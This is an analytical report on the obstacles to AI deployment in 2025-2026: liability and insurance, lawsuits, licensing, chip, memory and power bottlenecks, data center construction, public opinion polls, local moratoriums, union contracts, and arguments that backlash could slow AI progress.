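When an AI system harms someone, the organisation using it is usually liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company may be able to recover its losses from the software supplier, but suppliers' contracts often cap what they will pay.

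Suppose the invented car insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, and AI would save it $20 on each, or $2m in total. If one claim in 2,000 led to a lawsuit costing $30,000, the 50 lawsuits would cost $1.5m and the insurer would still gain $500,000. If the rate were one in 500, the lawsuits would cost $6m and the insurer would lose $4m. An insurer that can't tell which rate is right has good reason to start with a small trial, even if the lower rate is more likely.

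Businesses normally insure against risks like this, but cover for AI has become less certain. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. A company whose policy contains such a clause would itself have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes. Some specialist insurers have begun to sell cover for AI errors, so many companies may face higher costs rather than a complete barrier.

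Clearer rules could speed up deployment even if they were strict. Goldfarb and Teodoridis argue that settling who is liable would probably increase the use of AI in health care, and they consider this perhaps the least controversial reform. The EU has taken a step towards this with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. For software sold after 9 December 2026, people injured by a defect will be able to claim from the maker without proving negligence. That may reassure hospitals that buy AI, but makers may raise their prices or avoid risky uses.

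### What the lawsuits against AI companies seek

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The complaints say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. State suits like these typically seek financial penalties and a court order to change the company's behavior. If the states win, the result could be age checks and stricter limits on consumer chatbots, with little effect on an insurer's claims software.

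Nonprofits including Public Citizen sued in San Francisco in November to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. Such a court order would delay new capabilities, but businesses could presumably keep deploying the models they already have.

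So far, litigation has cost AI companies money without visibly slowing them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a claim by authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. That was a very large copyright settlement, but it equals about eight days of the company's revenue at its September 2026 rate.

### Looser rules and partial use

Some regulators have made AI easier to deploy. In January 2026 the FDA widened the range of doctor-advising software that it does not intend to review. The same month, Utah announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions without a doctor's approval, once doctors have checked an initial batch. Many forecasters might have expected regulators to take much longer to allow this.

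President Trump has also resisted new rules. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in November 2026 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). But the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Medical licences and malpractice claims fall mostly under state laws that long predate AI, so a federal campaign against AI regulation would leave those laws largely intact.

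Law doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to AI in health care, because adoption is incomplete even where federal review doesn't apply. Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that the FDA's authority doesn't extend to administrative software, wellness apps or many of the systems that advise clinicians. Yet *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) reports survey data in which only 27% of US hospitals used AI for operations. Individual doctors have adopted it faster. PBS's *AI in health care could save lives and money but not yet* reports that 66% had used AI in some way in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier, mostly for administrative or low-risk tasks.

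Doctors first used AI for low-risk tasks, which is consistent with law and liability discouraging them from using it for diagnosis. But they would probably have started with these tasks anyway, since mistakes in a letter do less harm than mistakes in a diagnosis.

Goldfarb and Teodoridis's earlier study of job advertisements found that hospitals that pay doctors through an integrated salary system, which are more likely to have professional managers, advertised more often for clinical and administrative staff with AI skills than hospitals more likely to be run by doctors. Both types are subject to the same federal rules, so something else must explain much of the difference. Doctors may have seen AI as a threat to their jobs or understood its weaknesses better. Construction employers asked for AI skills even less often than health care employers, although construction has far fewer rules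 about software. The advertisements predate ChatGPT and measure AI use only indirectly.

### How much work is behind strong legal barriers?

There is no standard estimate of this share, but occupational licensing gives a starting point. Roughly a fifth of American workers hold a licence, according to surveys by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Health care, the largest heavily regulated field, employed 11% of workers and accounted for over 17% of GDP in 2019.

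A fifth probably overstates how much work the law keeps from AI. That figure includes electricians and hairdressers, whose work today's AI can't do anyway, and licensed professionals spend many hours on paperwork that the law lets them hand over. If half of their hours go on tasks that only they may perform, the share falls to a tenth. Strict rules also cover some unlicensed work, such as credit decisions, which raises the figure. A reasonable guess is that strong legal barriers cover between a tenth and a fifth of all work.

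AI assists 6.3% of US work hours. Even if the law completely blocked AI in a fifth of all work hours, AI would be assisting only about 8% of the remaining hours. Law therefore can't be the main reason use is still so limited.

Licensing would matter much more later on. If AI eventually did 90% of the work in the four-fifths open to it and none in the rest, it would do 72% of all work. Without any change to licensing, a forecast that AI will do half of all work could still come true, but not a forecast of 90%.

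## Do chips, power and building sites limit how fast AI spreads?

Shortages of chips and power already limit the heaviest uses of AI, such as agents that write software for hours at a time. These shortages don't explain why AI assists only 6.3% of US work hours, because most office tasks need very little computing. Companies have also built data centers about as fast as the boldest forecasters expected, despite some long local delays.

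A shortage of computing power would hardly affect the invented car insurer with 100,000 claims a year. Suppose the model goes through each claim file ten times, reading 25,000 tokens and writing 1,000 each time. It would write a billion tokens a year, or about 32 a second, roughly the speed at which a chatbot answers one person. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that they could write about 6 billion tokens a second when running a large open-weight model on requests of this length.

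### From the chip factory to a running model

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the logic dies that do an AI chip's arithmetic. Companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix supply high-bandwidth memory, which holds the model and feeds it to the die quickly. TSMC then mounts the die and the memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. The finished chips go into racks in a data center, which needs cooling and a lot of electricity. That electricity comes from the grid through large transformers, or from gas turbines or fuel cells on site.

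| Link | Usual wait |
|---|---|
| From logic die to finished chip | About 12 weeks |
| Memory and packaging | The last 8 of those weeks |
| Installing delivered chips | A few weeks to six months |
| Constructing a very large data center | One to three years |
| Large power transformer | About two and a half years |
| Gas turbine | Three to seven years |
| Grid connection | One to seven years, depending on the region |

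The first two figures are assumptions in Epoch AI's model of chip supply. The installation times come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which notes that the cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. The power figures are older and rougher. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, gave the transformer figure in mid-2025. The seven-year wait for a grid connection dates from 2024, when Dominion Energy, the utility in northern Virginia, told developers of the largest sites to expect it.

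Developers can work on most of these links at the same time, so the slowest one usually determines when a site opens. The slowest is often the power supply, so many companies now generate their own electricity.

Chips take only weeks to make, but factory capacity limits how many can be made. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. Those designers could therefore get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but more memory requires new production lines, which take years to build. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. By October 2026 the main bottleneck was memory, according to *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026).

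### Companies have built about as much as the boldest forecasts said

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*: largest site in 2026 | About 1m H100-equivalents | About 700,000 by mid-2026 |
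| *Situational Awareness*: power of that site | About 1 gigawatt | About 1.1 gigawatts |
| *Situational Awareness*: AI chips sold in 2026 | Tens of millions of H100-equivalents | Probably about 33m |
| *Situational Awareness*: AI investment in 2026 | About $500bn | Close to $1 trillion |
| *AI 2027*: yearly growth in the world's AI computing power | 2.25-fold | About threefold in 2025, then 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 |
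| *AI 2027*: power used by the leading company at the end of 2027 | About 10 gigawatts | Not yet due |

Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026 were rough orders of magnitude, and they have held up very well. Amazon built the site in the first two rows for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at a cost of about $35bn, according to Epoch AI. By September 2026 SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had overtaken it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, but that figure covers only the computers, not the cooling.

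Aschenbrenner's next milestone is a site ten times as large in 2028, which would require the largest site to grow about 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold a year.

The figure of 33m chips for 2026 is extrapolated from 2025 sales. Companies had sold about 20m H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, so they sold about 13m in 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Applying that rate to 13m gives about 33m.

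*AI 2027* slightly underestimated growth in the world's computing power. This fits its writers' own grading, in which the predictions about computing did better than the rest. Its forecast of 10 gigawatts for the leading company also looks realistic. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecasts internally that it will have somewhat more than 10 in 2027.

Sales of computing power are growing much more slowly than in 2023, when they grew about sixfold, and Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown. These hints are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not entered its sales figures by July. Money could also run short. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would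 then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace.

### Delays in New Mexico and Texas

Local moratoriums and New York's pause on permits have stopped some projects. Two other cases from 2026 show how decisions about land and the grid can delay power for a site that already has funding and a customer.

Project Jupiter is a planned 2.5-gigawatt data center in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, where Oracle will run AI for OpenAI. The developers have talked of investing up to $165bn. In March the state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused to let the project's gas pipeline cross state land. Federal staff then objected to the pipeline company's April filing because it lacked documents on historic preservation, according to ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight*. Oracle replaced its planned gas turbines with fuel cells, which still need gas. Garcia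 Richard refused the route again in July, citing emissions, water use and the lack of benefit to state land.

In August the pipeline company moved the pipeline's opening date from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). This will delay the data center only if the buildings and fuel cells are ready before the gas arrives. The data center may be delayed by less than the pipeline's five and a half months, because work on the rest of the project has continued. Oracle's *AI Data Centers* page reported in October that the project had awarded more than $994m in contracts to New Mexico companies.

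In Texas the problem is a long queue for power. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts in August, 90% of them for data centers, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*. As of 2025, the grid's record demand was about 85 gigawatts. Most of the requests must be for sites that no one will build. ERCOT has disavowed its own demand forecasts, which would require Texas to more than quadruple its energy production in six years. It blames developers who apply too early, according to Cobler (2026), in *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*.

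Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of these requests on 3 August, after some data centers failed to answer a state survey about their water and power use. The audit checks how far along each project is, who owns it, and how it would affect the grid, water supplies and nearby communities. Projects that break the rules "must be denied connection to the Texas grid". ERCOT asked to extend several deadlines, but the state regulator let it keep processing projects in the meantime. The law firm Pillsbury still advises developers to assume that their connection, financing and construction schedules depend on passing the audit. The audit could delay serious projects by some months, but it would also help them if it removed speculative projects ahead of them in the queue.

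SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimates that the United States may add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027. Project Jupiter would be 5% of that, so a delay there would barely affect the national total. Even if half of the 50 gigawatts slipped into 2028, the country would still add 25 in 2027. All the world's AI computing drew only tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, about as much as New York State. Delays like these can therefore be very costly for one developer without slowing the spread of AI much.

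### Why agents use so much computing

To answer a request, a model first reads the whole input at once, which is mostly arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must fetch the model from memory again, along with stored results from everything it has read so far, so writing speed is limited mainly by how fast memory can deliver data.

A data center saves work by answering many people at once, because it can fetch the model once for all of them. But it has to keep separate notes for each person, and those notes grow with the length of the input. In Epoch AI's calculation, the same Nvidia chips could write 20 billion tokens a second on inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion on inputs of 25,000, and only 500 million on inputs of 128,000. An agent working with a large program or a long case history can easily reach 128,000 tokens, so going from a short question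 to a long agent task can cut the chips' output by a factor of 40.

Newer chips have reduced this problem. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Forecasts based only on raw computing power would therefore have underestimated the growth in capacity.

### Training and customers compete for the same chips

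AI companies use the same kinds of chip to train new models and to run existing ones. A company can move chips from one job to the other fairly quickly, but a chip can't do both at full speed. Suppose a company uses 600,000 chips for research and training and 400,000 to serve customers. If customer demand suddenly doubles and new chips are a year away, the company can move 400,000 chips from research and training, raise its prices or turn some customers away.

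AI companies have already had to ration computing power. In spring 2026 Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their limits faster at busy times, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as the number of developers using its programming agent reached four million a week. The two products appear to have been competing for computing power with each other, as well as with research.

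This makes some forecasts inconsistent. AI companies would need to keep a large share of chips to automate their own research, but they would need those chips for customers if AI did most office work. A forecaster who expects both at full speed in the same year may be counting some chips twice.

For a few years, though, the leading companies can avoid this trade-off by taking over computing power that others use. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other systems, such as those that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center that xAI built for its own models, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15bn a year. Anthropic's spending on computing reached nearly $10bn in the third quarter of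 2026, compared with $433m in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

That can't continue for long. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world makes chips and builds data centers.

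### What happens if demand outgrows capacity

In spring 2026, Google's AI and the industry as a whole were each processing about ten times as many tokens as a year earlier. The following illustrative example assumes that demand for AI at current prices grows tenfold a year, that capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, and that the two start in balance.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
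|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted use | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Capacity | 1 | 4.6 | 21.2 |
| Wanted use divided by capacity | 1 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| The same, if each task needs half as much computing every year | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Without efficiency gains, more than half of the demand for AI would go unmet after one year, and nearly four-fifths after two. Prices would rise until enough customers gave up. The last row shows that a fairly modest improvement in efficiency would remove almost the whole shortage.

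All three assumptions are uncertain. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow only 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, which would make the gap 2.9-fold after one year and 8.7-fold after two. The starting balance is also a guess. Estimates for the end of 2025 range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second for demand, and from 500 million to 20 billion for capacity. The tenfold growth is in tokens that companies actually processed, so capacity kept up over that year, probably because companies served many requests with smaller and more efficient models.

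### Could computing become more expensive than people?

The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) argued against Citrini's scenario of mass unemployment on the grounds that computing is scarce. Replacing office workers on a large scale would require far more computing than the world uses today, and firms would bid up its price as they automated more work. They would stop automating a task once the computing for it cost more than a person's time, so automation would slow even if the models kept improving.

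The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which is consistent with this argument. For the heaviest users, the cost of computing is already comparable to wages. Some of Apple's software engineers can reportedly use up to $300 of tokens a day. If such an engineer costs the company $200,000 a year, or $800 per working day, the tokens can add more than a third to the cost of employing them. If token prices tripled, the same usage would cost more than the engineer.

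The main reply is that the price of an hour on a chip matters less than the price of a finished task. According to Epoch AI, the cost of getting a given level of performance from AI has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says no other transformative technology in history has fallen in price as fast. Suppose a task costs $2 in computing if AI does it and $20 in wages if a person does. At the slowest rate in that range, the computing would cost 22 cents a year later. The price of chips would have to rise more than 90-fold in that year to make the person cheaper.

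But those falling costs apply to work that AI can already do. When a new model first becomes able to do a harder job, it may need hours of computing on scarce chips, and Citadel Securities' argument is much stronger in those cases. Expensive computing can postpone the start of deployment lag, but often by only a year or two if costs keep falling this fast.

If computing were expensive and in limited supply, firms would use it where it saves the most money, so they would automate highly paid work before poorly paid work that needs as many tokens. High prices would also encourage companies to make more chips, although memory makers need years to respond.

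The world may soon have enough computing power to replace office workers. Li and Bye used projected memory shipments to estimate how many AI agents could run on the chips made over two years. The estimate was tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. Those agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do today. Slow construction could delay them, and companies will want some of the chips for training. But if the estimate is even roughly right, by about 2028 a shortage of chips will no longer be a good reason to expect people to keep doing office work.

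## Has public opposition slowed AI?

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 120 American data center projects in the first half of 2026, but it hasn't visibly reduced the use of AI or the national pace of construction. But most of the opposition is recent, and very large data centers take one to three years to build, so much of the effect may not have appeared yet.

### Americans dislike AI and use it more

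Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected American adults. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap depended on the question. The table shows results from three of them, with the questions slightly shortened. The last row comes from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which reports on the Ipsos survey.

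| Pollster and month in 2026 | Question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% | 34% |
| Ipsos, October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | 42% |
| Ipsos, October | Is AI good or bad for you personally? | 49% | 50% |

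Pew's positive figure is so low partly because Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose. Even so, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by more than five to one in 2026, up from about two to one in 2021. Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately, and 80% said they were concerned and 35% excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of Americans must be both.

Wording matters even more when polls ask about extreme risks. In September, 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A month later, only 33% told Ipsos that AI posed a high risk of human extinction.

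Americans have used AI more even as their opinion of it has worsened. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%.

One reason is that giving up AI does almost nothing to prevent the harm people fear. A student who thinks chatbots are bad for education gains little by being the only one in the class to stop using them. Young adults show this pattern most clearly. In the Ipsos survey, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, more than in any older group. Yet *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a report from the progressive polling group Navigator, found that 75% of people aged 18 to 34 use AI at least once a week.

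People who dislike AI often don't get to choose whether it's used. Employers pick the software their staff use, and a customer of the hypothetical car insurer can't tell whether a person or a model read the claim.

Dislike of AI should matter more where customers can insist on dealing with a person. When Quinnipiac asked people to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both AI and a human to read theirs, and only 3% would rely on AI alone. But respondents didn't have to pay for the human reading, and some might change their minds if it added $100 to the bill. These preferences are also more likely to stop AI from replacing radiologists than to stop radiologists from using it.

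### Why data centers attract more opposition

A town council can do little about a chatbot, but it usually controls what developers may build on local land. Opposition to local data centers has also risen very quickly, from 32% of Americans in December 2025 to 58% by September 2026, according to Boudreau. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports even more opposition in a May Gallup poll, in which seven in ten people opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed.

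Pew found that the share of Americans who say data centers are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54% between January and August 2026. Over the same period, the share who say they are mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, and for the quality of life nearby, from 30% to 49% (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*).

Some of this rise may come from people hearing about data centers for the first time. Pew Research Center (2026) originally published January figures of 53% for the environment and 50% for energy costs, about a third higher than the ones Kennedy gives. Pew had probably left out the quarter or so of adults who had heard nothing about data centers. If so, the adults who had heard of them by January were already about as negative as the whole public was in August.

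Most opponents worry about problems that a developer could pay for or reduce. In a Quinnipiac poll, 72% of people who opposed a local data center gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums softens if companies promise to cover the electricity costs and limit the local environmental damage. Pennsylvania law now requires developers to fund their own energy infrastructure and get the local government's consent before the state will issue permits, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

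### From 8 new moratoriums a month to 173

American communities passed 8 data center moratoriums in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026, according to a survey by the legal researcher Michael Bommarito. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) cites the survey and puts the total at more than 300. The exact total is unclear, because Bommarito's April list already had 222 entries, and adding June's 173 would bring it to nearly 400. The lower figure may exclude moratoriums that have ended, or come from a different list.

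The April list also included some moratoriums that were never in force. According to the *Moratorium Nation* website, where Bommarito publishes the data, 148 of the 222 were in force, 24 were pending or proposed, and 50 had expired or otherwise ended. About 15 covered only things like battery storage or solar farms, not data centers.

A typical moratorium stops new applications while officials write rules on matters such as noise, water and power. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) found a median length of 365 days. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes most moratoriums as pauses rather than bans, though the new rules can make a project slower and more expensive.

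The outcomes vary widely:

- Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks, once it had created a new type of zoning district.
- Coweta County, Georgia, replaced a 180-day moratorium with permanent rules. Its board also approved Project Sail, a data center proposal worth about $17bn, by three votes to two. Shah (2026), in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S*, reports that residents are still fighting the project in court.
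- Howell Township, Michigan, passed a six-month moratorium after a developer proposed a $1bn campus backed by Meta. The developer withdrew its request.
- In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban.

The number of moratoriums is a poor guide to how much construction they stop. A moratorium in a township that no developer has approached counts as much as one in a county with ten proposals. Some of the most important places, including Loudoun County in Virginia, the world's largest data center market, have no legal power to impose one. In 2025, Loudoun instead began requiring special approval for data centers in industrial districts where developers could previously build them without it.

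New York went further than any other state. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order temporarily pausing certain state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, very large sites that often draw 100 megawatts or more. Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?* calls it the first statewide moratorium of its kind. Davis and Olson cite a SemiAnalysis estimate that the order had delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity by October, about 2% of what the firm thinks the whole country may add in 2027.

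### Where the figure of $198bn comes from

Money Talks News' *Across the US, Local Revolts Grow as AI Data Center Boom Expands* (2026), a USA TODAY story it carried in October 2026, said that opposition had stalled 120 data center projects worth $198bn. Those totals match the sum of two quarterly counts by Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects worth about $130bn for January to March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the April to June count as 45 projects worth $68bn.

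The $198bn total covers projects that opposition has "blocked or delayed", according to Data Center Watch, so it does not measure lost investment. A project that opens three months late adds its full value to the total, just as an abandoned one does. The total uses the proposed value of each project, and Bommarito warns that some proposals may be inflated and that developers would not have built all of them anyway. It also includes projects that developers gave up on in one county and built in another, even though the country still gets those data centers.

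In August 2026, McGuireWoods still put the value of blocked or delayed projects at $64bn, a figure Data Center Watch had published for the period up to early 2025.

The number of stalled projects fell by 40% between the first and second quarters, although moratoriums were spreading fast. June's moratoriums may have come too late in the quarter to affect many projects. Developers may also have begun to avoid places where they expected opposition, which would change where they build without adding to the number of stalled projects.

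### What the midterm elections changed

Merino (2026), in *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*, counted 41 measures in eight states to ban or restrict data centers before the elections on 3 November. Most must have been local, because there were so many in so few states. A ban that voters approve is probably harder to reverse than a council's one-year pause, but if the ban is local, developers can still build in the next county.

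So far the elections have changed investors' expectations more than the rules. The Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% two days after the vote, and investors worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. President Trump, a strong supporter of data centers, could veto any national moratorium it passed.

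State elections probably matter more, because states issue permits, regulate electricity companies and grant tax breaks. Data Center Watch reports that lawmakers in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and that Maine came within one House vote of adopting a moratorium.

It is less clear whether data centers decided any races. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* includes a forecast that opposition to data centers would sway certain 2026 elections. The report graded the forecast partly correct before the November results were known, because critics of data centers had already won primaries. But in September, 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, up from 7% in December, while 60% named inflation and the cost of living. The two issues overlap, because people's most common worry about data centers is higher utility bills. A candidate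 could win votes by opposing data centers even if few voters cared about AI itself.

### What unions have stopped and what they have priced

Some workers have won limits on automation through their contracts. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024. In February 2025 it ratified a contract, running until September 2030, that bans fully automated equipment but lets ports add semi-automated cranes if they add a union worker for each one.

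This rule reduces the savings from semi-automation. If a new crane removes the need for three workers and the port has to add one, the port still saves two people's wages. If the crane replaces only one worker, the port saves no wages and will buy the crane only if it moves containers faster or more safely.

Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Under their new three-year contract, AI could not count as a writer, so a studio could not reduce a writer's pay or credit by supplying an AI-written first draft. Studios also could not require writers to use AI, though writers could use it if the studio agreed. The contract did not stop studios from training AI models on scripts, and the union only reserved the right to challenge this.

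The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which also went on strike in 2023, mostly won rights to consent and payment. A studio needed an actor's permission to create a digital replica, and generally had to pay for the days the actor would have worked in person. That removed much of the saving from copying actors who were already in a film. Studios could still use wholly artificial performers if they told the union and negotiated over payment.

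These contracts have effects in a few industries, but only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Most claims handlers and programmers have no contract that limits what their employer can automate. The contracts also bind only the employers that sign them, so a new film company could use AI heavily to compete with the studios.

### Does faster progress provoke its own resistance?

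Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that faster progress and deployment create more resistance, which then slows both of them down. "Homeostatic" describes a system that corrects itself, as the body does when it sweats to cool down. If Leicht is right, forecasters could be correct about the technology and still be wrong about the dates, because they assumed that resistance would stay the same as progress sped up. Leicht describes three ways that faster progress could lead to a slowdown.

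The first is strain inside AI companies. A company whose customers multiply within months has to hire many people for marketing, legal work, reliability and management. Its leaders then have less time for research, and the company may become less inventive. Leicht doesn't expect smaller rivals to pull ahead, because the leading companies have already secured much of the limited supply of the best chips.

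He thinks this is probably the weakest of the three effects, and the evidence from 2026 supports him. Anthropic and OpenAI grew extremely fast, and their models improved more than most forecasters had expected. The strain may have slowed progress, but it didn't stop it.

The second is competition between customers and research for chips, whose supply in any year depends largely on decisions made years earlier. Leicht points out that if an agent can work for twice as long and people use it twice as often, it needs four times as much computing power. He doubts that efficiency gains will solve this, because users with a lot at stake will want the best model, which is usually expensive to run. He also doubts that a government racing with China would reserve chips for research, since it would need those chips to run useful military systems.

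AI companies rationed computing power in spring 2026, as one would expect from Leicht's argument, but capacity was also growing fast, so this effect has been fairly mild so far.

The third is political backlash. When change is slow, people have time to retrain, move or retire. Leicht contrasts mechanised weaving, which arrived suddenly and led to violent uprisings, with farm machinery, which spread slowly enough for workers to find other jobs. He disagrees with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the US president is so committed to AI that he ignores demands to regulate it. Leicht thinks that a president who ignored mass job losses would give state governments and the other party a popular cause.

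Leicht considers four ways out of this cycle and thinks none of them is particularly likely:

- AI could speed up AI research enough to overcome the friction. Leicht doubts that a shortage of engineers is what mainly limits research, and faster research would still need chips.
- AI could help companies make more chips, or help governments manage the disruption. He finds this more plausible but expects it to be hard and slow.
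- Companies could keep improving AI without releasing it, which would avoid much of the public reaction. He expects investors and governments to demand proof that AI is useful before they pay for ever larger projects.
- People could use AI directly instead of going through existing institutions, as when someone generates an image instead of hiring a designer. He thinks this works less well for money and health, where people want an institution they can trust.

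The third way out may be easier than Leicht suggests. An AI company can sell one model to the public and use the revenue to pay for a stronger one that it keeps for internal use. The sales would prove to investors that its AI is useful without the public seeing its most capable system.

### Why construction continued as opposition grew

Companies kept building data centers very quickly in 2026 despite a steep rise in opposition, which is some evidence that backlash doesn't slow AI. But 2026 was only a partial test of Leicht's argument, because he expected people to react to losing their jobs and to seeing AI do things they thought only humans could do. Most opponents of data centers are worried about bills and water, and unemployment is still only 4%. Nobody knows how strong the backlash would be if AI caused mass layoffs.

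Construction may have continued because the opposition is weak. Most moratoriums last about a year, many cover places where few developers want to build, and companies can sometimes win over residents by paying for the power they use.

Public opposition also has a delayed effect. Suppose a developer expected a permit in June 2026 and planned to open a data center two years later. A one-year moratorium would move the opening from June 2028 to June 2029, without changing the number of data centers that open in 2026 or 2027. SemiAnalysis reports that nearly half of the capacity the United States may add in 2027 was already at an advanced stage of construction by October. New moratoriums can do little to stop that construction.

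Developers may instead be building elsewhere. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that demand for computing persists after a government bans a data center, so the facility "simply goes elsewhere". Bommarito also describes developers moving to neighbouring communities. But those communities often pass their own moratoriums, and developers now face temporary bans across wide areas of southeast Michigan and central Georgia. Moving gets harder as moratoriums spread, although developers will still be able to turn to states such as Virginia, where local governments can't impose them.

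Data from the next few years could show which explanation matters most.

| Explanation | What the data would show by 2029 |
|---|---|
| Opposition is weak | Most stalled projects open on their original sites, close to their original dates |
| Its effect is delayed | Far fewer data centers open in 2028 and 2029 than developers had planned before the moratoriums |
| Building moves elsewhere | Stalled projects reappear in other places, and the national total holds up |

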